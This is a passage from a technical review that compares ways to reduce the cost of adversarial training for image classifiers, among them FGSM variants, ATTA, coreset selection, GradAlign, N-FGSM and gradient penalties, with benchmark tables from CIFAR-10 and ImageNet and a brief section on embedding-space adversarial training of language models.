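| FGSM with random start | 15 | 0.75 million | 0.75 million | 1.5 million | 6.3 |

(In free training, the attack steps and the weight updates share their gradient computations.)

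PGD training needed the fewest adversarial examples but was no faster than free training. FGSM needed 50% more examples than PGD but finished in just over a third of the time. Running time closely follows the total number of gradient computations, so using fewer adversarial examples saves time only to the extent that it reduces that total.

The learning-rate schedule had an even larger effect. The original PGD training by Mądry and colleagues took 205 passes to reach 45.8%, while PGD training with the new schedule reached 45% in ten. The comparison is rough because the networks and test attacks differed, but it suggests that a developer can cut the number of adversarial examples about twentyfold without changing how they are made. An experiment therefore needs a baseline with a well-tuned schedule before a reduction can be attributed to stable explanations.

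PGD training also kept improving beyond the target. It reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, which is about 40 passes at the measured speed. This took four times as many adversarial examples and added less than six percentage points.

### Reusing perturbations between passes

Ordinary PGD training starts every attack from the unaltered image, even though it attacked the same image one pass earlier. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, suspected that this was wasteful, because a network changes little from one pass to the next. They saved a copy of the network after each of three successive passes, made adversarial examples against each copy and tried them on the network from the following pass. Both of their measures of transfer were above 0.93, where 1 means the examples lost no strength. Examples made against separately trained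 networks transferred less well.

ATTA stores each image's perturbation and continues the attack from there on the next pass, so the steps accumulate across passes. On CIFAR-10, ten passes with one step each raised the loss as much as a fresh twelve-step attack.

Developers usually crop and flip training images at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels it was made for. ATTA reverses the crop or flip before storing the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy was 42.6% instead of 51.0%. Networks also change quickly early in training, which makes the first perturbations useless later, so ATTA discards all stored perturbations every ten passes.

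Zheng and colleagues compared training methods on a wide residual network, with a perturbation limit of about 8 and a twenty-step PGD test attack:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 47.1% | 2,027 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 47.7% | 640 |
| YOPO | 48.2% | 335 |
| ATTA, one step per pass | 51.0% | 134 |
| ATTA, ten steps per pass | 54.3% | 690 |

YOPO also reduces the computation needed for attack steps. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), it computes the gradient at the output of the network's first layer once, then reuses it for several updates of the perturbation.

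One-step ATTA was fifteen times as fast as PGD training, but reuse accounts for only part of this. Ten-step ATTA takes as many attack steps per example as the PGD baseline and was still three times as fast, most likely because Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA for only 40 passes. Cutting the steps from ten to one made it another five times as fast. The short schedule may also explain some of the gain in accuracy. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) reports that robust accuracy on test images peaks very early in PGD training and then falls.

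Stable explanations might have helped in the ATEX experiment by keeping a fixed set of adversarial examples useful for longer. But Zheng and colleagues' measurements suggest that examples already stay useful for several passes in an ordinary network. That leaves less room for ATEX to help, at least after the rapid changes of early training.

ATTA still makes a new adversarial example from every image on every pass, so it reduces the number of attack steps but not the number of examples. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) points out that it also needs extra memory. For CIFAR-10, the stored perturbations amount to about 154 million numbers, which is manageable, but the total grows with image size and dataset size.

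### Attacking only some of the images

A more direct way to use fewer adversarial examples is to attack only some of the training images. In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) chose these images in advance and trained on the rest unaltered. They ranked the images by how uncertain a normally trained network had been about each one and attacked the most uncertain first. They trained with seven-step PGD and tested with AutoAttack. The perturbation limit was a Euclidean distance of 0.5, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those at $\varepsilon=8$.

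| CIFAR-10 images attacked | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | All 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.1% | 59.1% | 64.9% | 66.3% | 66.8% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| With TRADES | 57.2% | 62.1% | 66.1% | 67.7% | 67.6% | 66.4% | 69.0% |

Attacking only half of the images lowered robust accuracy by less than three points and, over the full 200 passes, required 5 million adversarial examples instead of 10 million. Attacking the easiest images first did much worse, but a random subset did about as well as the hardest images, so a developer can skip the ranking and the extra network it requires.

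Robustness even carries over to classes that the developer never attacks during training. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the 5,000 pictures of cats, robust accuracy on the other nine classes was 37.8%. When they attacked only cars, it was 17.1%.

In the second row of the table, a change to the training loss does reduce the number of adversarial examples needed. Losch and colleagues reached 66% with 20,000 attacked images when they used TRADES, and needed 25,000 without it. TRADES led by 5.1 points at 5,000 images but by only 1.4 at 25,000. It was behind at 40,000, and the two were equal when all images were attacked. The dip at 40,000 may be noise, or it may be because Losch and colleagues used a different penalty weight at each size. TRADES also lowered clean accuracy at 20,000 images from 89.7% to 85.6%. The ATEX experiment tested only one size, 50,000 examples, so it would fill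 one column of a table like this.

*Coreset selection* chooses the images during training. The idea is to find a small weighted set $S$ whose training gradient is close to the gradient for all the images:

$$\min_{S,\,\gamma}\;\Big\|\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta L_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,\nabla_\theta L_j\Big\| .$$

Here $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on image $i$, and $\gamma_j$ is the weight on selected image $j$. Finding the best set exactly is infeasible, so the developer uses a greedy algorithm and repeats the selection periodically as the network changes. Each selection needs an adversarial example for every image, but a weak attack can generate them.

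*Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) tests this on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8$, using ten-step PGD for training and fifty-step PGD with ten restarts for testing. A ResNet-18 trained first on all the images and then on a selected half (the coreset) reached 45.2% robust accuracy in 148 minutes. Training on all the images throughout reached 41.4% in 293 minutes and generated 6 million adversarial examples over 120 passes. The published settings leave the coreset run's total somewhat uncertain, but 3 million fits the halved running time.

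In the same study, the results on a larger network again depended heavily on the baseline. Halving the number of passes, without a coreset, raised robust accuracy from 45.5% to 48.9% and cut training time from 2,713 to 1,024 minutes. This was both faster and more robust than the best coreset run on the original schedule, which reached 42.2% in 1,364 minutes. Adding coreset selection to the shorter schedule cut the time further, to 523 minutes, with robust accuracy at 49.0%. Coreset selection also cut FGSM training from 31 minutes to 16 without lowering robust accuracy. Methods that reduce different parts of the computation can therefore be combined.

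Other studies differ on which images to attack. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) uses a simple attack to find the images that are easiest to turn into adversarial examples, then restricts adversarial training to those. It reports comparable robustness with training 2 to 3.5 times as fast. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that leaving out hard images makes a network more robust. This seems to contradict Losch and colleagues, but they kept every image in training and varied only which ones they attacked. The 2026 study removed hard images altogether, from small training sets in which they made up at least half, and kept random ones.

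*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks the 25% of each batch closest to the decision boundary and includes attacking a random 25% among its comparisons. Random subsets did well for Losch and colleagues, so a selection rule should beat this control before we credit it with the saving.

### Starting adversarial training late

A developer can also train on unaltered images at first and start making adversarial examples later. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) reports that replacing adversarial examples with unaltered images in the early phase gave comparable accuracy. A possible reason is that a finished network treats adversarial examples from early in its training much like unaltered images, so they probably did little to help it resist attacks.

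*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) recommends starting adversarial training between passes 110 and 140, after the first drop in the learning rate and before the second. In a run of 200 passes, that would remove 55% to 70% of the adversarial examples. Starting near the very end removes more but usually leaves the network with poor robustness.

Two papers disagree on whether the developer can go further and start from a fully trained network. The 2020 study on affordability advises against it and ends the normal phase after a set number of passes. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* argues that adversarial fine-tuning can make any trained network more robust, and that a suitable learning-rate schedule limits overfitting. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. It is usually very low by the end of normal training, and raising it again lets the network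 change more.

Hahnemann and colleagues fine-tuned their PGD-AT models in this way. They did not compare this with adversarial training from scratch, so the saving is unknown.

Tang and colleagues also started from pretrained classifiers, so both sides of their comparison already had the benefit of a late start. ATEX has to add considerably more than a few extra passes of ordinary training would, because those passes take little time. If one takes an eighth as long as a pass of seven-step PGD, a developer could run roughly 65 of them in the time Hahnemann and colleagues needed for a single pass of ATEX.

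### Perturbing a language model's internal vectors

Adversarial training of language models has a different bottleneck. An attacker can't move a word slightly in the direction of a gradient, because the result would not be a word. Attacks on text therefore search for replacements by running the model on many candidates, which is slow to repeat throughout training.

A language model first converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Because these numbers can change by small amounts, developers can perturb them with gradient steps, much as they would pixels, instead of searching for adversarial text. This is called embedding-space adversarial training. The perturbed embedding needn't correspond to any real text.

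Developers can also perturb the activations in a later layer. Each attack step then takes less compute, because the earlier layers run only once and backpropagation stops at the perturbed layer. Later layers seem to suit encoder models, which developers often use to classify text. For decoder models, which generate text, researchers have improved robustness by perturbing several layers at once.

These methods reduce the work per adversarial example but not the number of examples. They also make testing harder, because a limit on the size of an embedding perturbation doesn't translate into a limit on how many words an attacker may change. A model that resists perturbed embeddings still has to be tested against attacks made of actual text.

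### What an explanation-based method has to beat

The table lists one or two methods from each group of image experiments. Figures in brackets are for PGD training in the same study. All rows use CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8, except the subset row, which uses the Euclidean limit of 0.5.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Test attack | Adversarial examples (millions) | Attack steps (millions) | Minutes |
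|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $m=8$ | 46.3% (45.5%) | PGD-20, 10 restarts | 10.25 (10.25) | 10.25 (71.75) | 785 (5,418) |
| FGSM with random start | 45% (45%) | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 0.75 (0.5) | 0.75 (3.5) | 6 (17) |
| ATTA, one step | 51.0% (47.1%) | PGD-20 | 2 (not given) | 2 (not given) | 134 (2,027) |
| Attacking half the images | 66.3% (69.0%) | AutoAttack | 5 (10) | 35 (70) | not given |
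| Coreset of half the images | 45.2% (41.4%) | PGD-50, 10 restarts | about 3 (6) | about 30 (60) | 148 (293) |
| PGD-AT fine-tuning by Hahnemann and colleagues | 45.5% (not given) | PGD | 0.4 (not given) | 2.8 (not given) | 15 (not given) |

The minutes are comparable only within a row, because the hardware and the networks differ.

FGSM with a random start is the hardest baseline for ATEX to beat, reaching 45% robust accuracy with 1.5 million gradient computations. If ATEX averages 100 noisy gradient maps per image, as Tang and colleagues did elsewhere in their paper, then computing the reference directions for CIFAR-10 takes 5 million gradient computations, more than three times as many as the whole FGSM run. ATEX would therefore need more computation than FGSM even if the stabilised model needed no adversarial examples.

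Computing the directions with ten noisy maps per image takes 0.5 million gradient computations. Each ATEX pass then adds at least another 0.1 million, because the developer trains on both the image and its perturbed copy. If ATEX halved the FGSM training that follows, it would save 0.75 million. The developer would then need slightly fewer computations overall with one or two passes of ATEX but more with three, and Hahnemann and colleagues used 200 passes.

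ATEX might be more useful at higher levels of robustness, where adversarial training takes far more computation. The leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, have passed 70% at $\varepsilon=8$. They used much larger networks and tens of millions of generated training images, which means many more adversarial examples. None of the experiments in the table measured savings near that level of robustness.

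## Experiments that keep gradients stable so that one attack step is enough

FGSM training with a random start was the hardest baseline for ATEX to beat, but it works only in a narrow range of settings because of catastrophic overfitting. Several researchers have tried to widen that range by penalising unstable input gradients throughout adversarial training. Their experiments test the curvature argument more directly than the ATEX paper did, because they measure whether one attack step is enough once the gradients are stable. One step is enough with the best of these penalties, though the result still falls short of ten-step PGD. The penalty also takes a lot of computation, and strong random noise without a penalty works about as well.

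### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8$. For more than 20 passes through the data, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Then PGD accuracy suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes the same pattern in a run where accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass.

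Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, which is the cosine between the loss gradient at a test image and the loss gradient at a randomly perturbed copy within the limit, averaged over images. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. At the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. At the same time, the FGSM and PGD perturbations no longer matched, so the one-step examples were far from the worst case.

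This counts against any method that stabilises the gradients only beforehand. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 at its random starting weights and 0.95 shortly before the collapse, so stable gradients at the start evidently didn't prevent the collapse. A network fine-tuned with ATEX might stay stable for longer, but the ATEX paper has no measurement of this.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, where they could look for the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified pixel-level noise, so a tiny random change to the image switched many of the network's units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find particular filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

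### GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ changes each pixel by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The developer multiplies $\Omega$ by a weight $\lambda$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used $\lambda=0.2$ at $\varepsilon=8$ and $\lambda=2$ at $\varepsilon=16$.

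GradAlign is a penalty on unstable explanations in all but name. In ATEX's definition of stability, suppose that $\gamma$ may vary with $\Delta x$, as Tang and colleagues evidently intended. For a given $\Delta x$, the smallest distance between the two maps is then

$$\min_{\gamma>0}\big\|\phi(x+\Delta x)-\gamma\,\phi(x)\big\|_2=\|\phi(x+\Delta x)\|_2\,\sin\vartheta ,$$

where $\vartheta$ is the angle between the maps (if it is below 90°). GradAlign uses $1-\cos\vartheta$ instead. Both are zero when the map keeps its direction. However, ATEX's quantity also shrinks when the gradient merely gets shorter, and it takes the worst nearby input where GradAlign takes a random one.

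GradAlign uses the gradient of the loss, whereas an explanation map usually comes from the output for one class. If that output is the probability of the correct class, the ATEX theorem shows that its gradient and the loss gradient point in opposite directions at every input, so GradAlign penalises changes in the map's direction. If the output is the raw class score, this relationship may not hold, and the loss gradient is the better target for a defence because attackers follow it.

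### Robust accuracy with and without GradAlign

In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) compared several training methods, including their own N-FGSM, which adds noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes with each method, then attacked each network using fifty-step PGD with ten restarts and the same perturbation limit as in training. They averaged the results over three runs.

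| Training | $\varepsilon=4$ | $\varepsilon=6$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=10$ | $\varepsilon=12$ | $\varepsilon=16$ | Gradient computations per image per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
| FGSM with random start | 66.1% | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 67.1% | 56.3% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 26.6% | about 6 |
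| N-FGSM | 67.1% | 56.6% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% | 2 |
| Two-step PGD | 67.6% | 57.4% | 49.6% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 9.6% | 3 |
| Ten-step PGD | 68.3% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% | 11 |

The figure of 6 gradient computations for GradAlign is converted from its measured running time, which is about three times that of FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the slowdown to double backpropagation.

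From $\varepsilon=8$ upwards, plain FGSM training collapses and leaves the network with no useful defence, while training with GradAlign still provides one. At 4 and 6, where plain FGSM training doesn't collapse, adding GradAlign doesn't improve the defence. All these networks trained on the same number of adversarial examples, so if stable gradients made each example more effective in general, GradAlign should have led at the smaller limits as well. It may have had little to correct there, since gradients tend to stay aligned in runs that don't collapse.

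The test proposed for ATEX was whether adversarial training adds more robust accuracy with stabilisation than without it, that is, whether $R_{AT}-R_A$ exceeds $R_T-R_0$. GradAlign passes this test easily in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at $\varepsilon=8$. Robust accuracy was 0.00% with no defence, 0.02% with FGSM training alone and 47.6% with FGSM training and GradAlign together. They saw no significant improvement from GradAlign without adversarial examples. These results are the best evidence so far that stable gradients can make adversarial training more effective.

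The gain is so large because the baseline is a collapsed network. Stopping FGSM training just before the collapse gave 36.4% robust accuracy, and two-step PGD gave 48.4% without any penalty. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD lowered this slightly, to 47.8%. At $\varepsilon=16$, where two-step PGD often collapses, adding GradAlign raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to 29.8%. GradAlign seems to help only when it prevents a collapse.

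Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain, because both models dropped by two or three points under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=8$. The GradAlign model kept 44.5% accuracy and the random-start model 42.8%.

Penalising the gradient's length can also prevent the collapse at moderate limits. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised the squared length instead of changes in direction, FGSM training reached 46.7% at $\varepsilon=8$, a point less than with GradAlign. At $\varepsilon=16$, it averaged 13.6% and varied widely between runs, while GradAlign held steady at 28.9%. Controlling the direction therefore matters more at large limits. At $\varepsilon=8$, a method like ATEX, which shortens the gradient as a side effect, could get much the same benefit without making the gradient more stable.

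GradAlign also needs tuning. De Jorge and colleagues found that the default weight of 0.2 didn't prevent a collapse on a longer training schedule, so they had to raise it to 0.632. On SVHN with a larger network, they found no competitive setting for $\varepsilon\ge6$, though they don't rule out that one exists.

On ImageNet it is hard to predict when the penalty is needed. At $\varepsilon=6$, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% robust accuracy for plain FGSM and 0.1% with a random start. De Jorge and colleagues got the opposite, with 0.1% for plain FGSM and 16.5% with a random start. Both used similar training recipes, so small details or luck may determine whether a run collapses.

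### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues turned their measure $\rho$, the largest departure of the loss from a straight line within the perturbation limit, into a training method. Their loss for one image is

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\rho(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_*^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big| ,$$

where $\delta_*$ is the permitted change at which the straight-line prediction is furthest off, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The $\rho$ term makes the loss close to linear. The last term limits how much the loss rises along that line. The developer finds $\delta_*$ with gradient steps, much as in PGD, but looks for the greatest non-linearity instead of the highest loss. The result therefore needn't be an adversarial example, although finding it takes the same kind of work.

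The best results were on ImageNet at $\varepsilon=4$. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with two attack steps per image and reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with thirty steps. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores, so it was about five times as fast. The number of gradient computations alone would suggest a speedup of about ten times, since two attack steps and a weight update need 3 per image, while thirty steps and an update need 31. The actual speedup was probably smaller because the penalty adds an input gradient to the loss, which requires double backpropagation.

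Most of the gain in accuracy came from the last term of the loss, which limits the size of the gradient along $\delta_*$ but is not a condition on stability. Without it, the linearity term gave a robust accuracy of 41.3% on ImageNet, only 1.6 points above adversarial training. The last term added the other 5.7 points.

On CIFAR-10, the case for fewer steps is weaker. With 10 and 15 steps on two networks, the method beat adversarial training by two to three points under the strongest attack, but those step counts save nothing over ordinary PGD training. With fewer steps, the results under the same attack at $\varepsilon=8$ were as follows:

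| Attack steps in training | Adversarial training | Local linearity regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 45.9% | not given |
| 16 | 46.1% | not given |

One attack step wasn't enough, even with the penalty. Two steps with the penalty did almost as well as four without it, but the penalty requires double backpropagation, so dropping two steps reduces total computation only slightly. The four-step and sixteen-step runs also used a slightly wider network.

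The zero for two-step adversarial training also seems to come from a problem with that run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48.4% from two-step PGD on a smaller network with no penalty, although under a somewhat different attack. To explain the difference, they point to their learning-rate schedule and step size, and to Qin and colleagues' different optimiser for the attack steps.

Strengthening the attack reduces accuracy less with this method than with adversarial training. When Qin and colleagues went from their weaker attacks to their strongest on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for a network trained with the penalty and by 5.6 points for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate under the weaker attack but fell behind under the strongest.

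### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether low curvature is the main reason that adversarial training works or only a by-product. To find out, they lowered the curvature directly, with a method called CURE. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on unaltered images:

$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $z$ is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient, and $h$ is the distance moved. The penalty therefore measures curvature in the direction of an FGSM attack. Unlike GradAlign, it also penalises changes in the gradient's length.

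They give $h=1.5$ for pixel values from 0 to 255, which would move each pixel by only 0.03. They probably used a 0–1 scale, where the same $h$ moves each pixel by about 7 of the 255 levels, close to the attacker's limit of $\varepsilon=8$.

After 20 passes of fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. A hundred PGD steps lowered the larger network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%, so there was little sign of gradient masking. Low curvature seems to account for much, but not all, of the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

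CURE trains on no adversarial examples, but it still has to compute one gradient at each image to find $z$ and another at the shifted point, then differentiate through both. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare two backward passes for the penalty with around ten for a strong attack, but this comparison leaves out the extra work of differentiating through the gradients.

Adding adversarial examples to CURE training helped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined the CURE penalty with FGSM training, and their ResNet-18 reached 47.3% at $\varepsilon=8$ and 25.4% at $\varepsilon=16$. The result at $\varepsilon=8$ is 11 points higher than with CURE alone, although the training schedules differed.

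### Strong noise works without a penalty

de Jorge and colleagues dispute that a penalty is needed at all. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise to the image and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy copy:

$$x'=x+\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big).$$

By default, N-FGSM uses a step $\alpha$ equal to $\varepsilon$ and noise $\eta$ with each entry between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. FGSM with a random start uses half as much noise and clips the result to within $\varepsilon$ of the original image. N-FGSM doesn't clip, because clipping cancels part of the FGSM step when the noise is strong.

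In the comparison above, N-FGSM matched GradAlign up to $\varepsilon=8$ and beat it by one to two points from $\varepsilon=10$ to $16$, with a third of the computation. AutoAttack gave similar results, with 44.4% for N-FGSM and 44.1% for GradAlign at $\varepsilon=8$. N-FGSM also didn't collapse on the longer schedule where GradAlign failed with its default weight. But N-FGSM's settings sometimes need adjusting too. De Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise for a larger network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=16$.

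A larger attack step needs more noise. With noise of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.7% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$, but a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ gave zero. Noise without an FGSM step gave some protection at small perturbation limits but little at larger ones.

N-FGSM also casts doubt on an earlier explanation of why a random start helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that it helps by making the perturbation shorter, since the loss is closer to linear over short distances. They showed that plain FGSM with a step of 7 instead of 8 did about as well as a random start, at 45.4% against 45.6% (both with early stopping). But the average squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation is more than twice that of plain FGSM, and training still doesn't collapse, so shortening the perturbation is evidently not the only way to prevent collapse.

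Stable gradients may still matter. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image and found it nearly linear after training with N-FGSM or GradAlign, but badly distorted after training with plain FGSM. They suspect that strong noise smooths the loss implicitly. If so, a developer can get stable gradients without double backpropagation.

This result makes a noise control for ATEX more important, because ATEX's sideways moves are close to random noise. But at $\varepsilon=8$ on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM noise has a typical Euclidean length of about 2 with pixel values scaled to 0–1, whereas ATEX's sideways moves in the manipulation tests had a length of at most 0.08.

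### Causes and cheaper remedies proposed in 2025 and 2026

The fall in gradient alignment describes the collapse well but doesn't explain why training causes it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the collapse to movement of the weights. The paper saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of them, and found that the weights drift in a direction that the training loss doesn't reflect. This fits the training curves, where the loss on FGSM examples shows no sign of the coming collapse.

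*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer whenever it appears. In this account, the FGSM perturbation itself becomes a trigger. That would explain why accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, higher than the accuracy of about 85% that their FGSM-trained networks reached on unaltered images.

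Individual examples may show an early sign of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few FGSM examples start to have a lower loss than the original images. An attack is supposed to raise the loss, so the gradient at those images has already become misleading. Penalising these abnormal examples prevented the collapse with negligible extra computation. These accounts needn't conflict, since drifting weights could produce both the abnormal examples and the trigger.

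*SORA* (2026) sorts the remedies into noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and regularisation. Among remedies with published running times, one of the fastest is in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025). It replaces FGSM's fixed limit on each pixel with a limit on the perturbation's overall size, measured by a norm that adapts to the gradient. This adds only some gradient norm calculations to FGSM, and training took 1.02 times as long. With a noisy start and a consistency term added, the method reached 49.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best single-step methods in the same benchmark. These results make GradAlign's threefold running time hard to justify.

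### How much of the saving the penalty takes back

In de Jorge and colleagues' comparison, each run in the table made one adversarial example per image in each of 30 passes, or 1.5 million in all, but the methods needed different amounts of computation. Ten-step PGD took 16.5 million gradient computations, including the weight updates, while FGSM and N-FGSM each took 3 million. GradAlign took the equivalent of about 9 million because its penalty added about 6 million, or 44% of the 13.5 million that FGSM saved compared with PGD.

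A developer could also spend those 9 million gradient computations on five-step PGD. Qin and colleagues found that four steps worked practically as well as sixteen at $\varepsilon=8$, so GradAlign probably saves no computation at that limit compared with a sensible number of PGD steps. Two-step PGD took half as much computation as GradAlign and was more robust at every limit up to 12. GradAlign has a clear advantage over it only at larger limits, where two-step PGD tends to collapse.

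None of these experiments measured how many adversarial examples were needed to reach a set target. Plain FGSM training at $\varepsilon=8$ collapsed before it reached 45%, so making more examples would not have helped. GradAlign and N-FGSM let the developer keep training past that point. They helped by keeping later examples useful rather than by reducing the number the network needed.

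## Experiments that replace adversarial examples with a gradient penalty

GradAlign and N-FGSM still attack every image once per pass. Several researchers have dropped the attack and trained on unaltered images with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. On ImageNet, one of these models reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The penalty directly controls only the size of the gradients, and small gradients aren't necessarily stable, so this result may not be the extreme case of the ATEX claim that it appears to be.

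### Why the penalty stands in for an attack

If the perturbation limit is small, the loss is close to a straight line within it, and a change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta^\top\nabla_x L$. The FGSM step makes this rise as large as possible, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\delta^\top\nabla_x L=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 .$$

For three pixels with gradients of 3, −1 and 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case rise is $0.1\times4.5=0.45$. If the perturbation is limited by Euclidean distance instead, the worst-case rise is $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ by the same argument. Each way of measuring the perturbation has a matching norm for the gradient, called the dual norm.

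Putting this estimate into the min-max problem turns adversarial training into ordinary training with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1\big].$$

In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) use this derivation to show that one-step adversarial training amounts to a gradient penalty. They also estimate how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example as $(\ell_0-L)/\|\nabla_x L\|$, where $\ell_0$ is the lowest loss at which the model misclassifies an image.

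The derivation makes the saving look less impressive, because a developer who uses the penalty still computes the same input gradient that FGSM would use, and then has to differentiate through it. The developer makes no adversarial examples, but the computation per image is about the same as for FGSM training or higher.

### Early results on small networks and ImageNet

The penalty dates from the early 1990s, when Drucker and LeCun used it to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested it as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They penalised the squared Euclidean length of the gradient in small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letter images.

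They compared the penalty with FGSM training at $\varepsilon=0.3$. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better against adversarial examples made on other networks with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.3, and the penalty was generally better at larger $\varepsilon$. The penalised networks did less well against attacks computed on the networks themselves. The penalty slightly more than doubled the time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it, partly because each batch included both normal and adversarial images. Penalised networks seemed to need more batches to converge, so the saving in total time may have been smaller.

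Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the need for double backpropagation. They estimated the gradient's length from two values of the loss:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2\approx\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h},$$

where $d$ is a unit vector along the gradient and $h$ is a small distance. The developer computes $d$ first and then treats it as a constant, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

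When the limit applies to each pixel, $d$ follows the sign of the gradient, so $x+hd$ is a very small FGSM step. With $h=0.01$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image changes by about a twentieth of one brightness level. Whether this method trains on adversarial examples therefore depends partly on how the term is defined.

These are their CIFAR-10 results, converted from error rates. They attacked 1,000 images with four different attacks and kept the best result for each image:

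| Training | Clean | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Seven-step PGD at $\varepsilon=2$ | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD at $\varepsilon=8$ | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

Training with the gradient penalty took less than half the time of adversarial training and was nearly as robust at the smaller perturbation limit. Finlay and Oberman report a gap of about five points. At $\varepsilon=8$, that figure holds only against the model adversarially trained for the smaller limit. The model adversarially trained at $\varepsilon=8$ was almost 13 points ahead of the model trained with the penalty.

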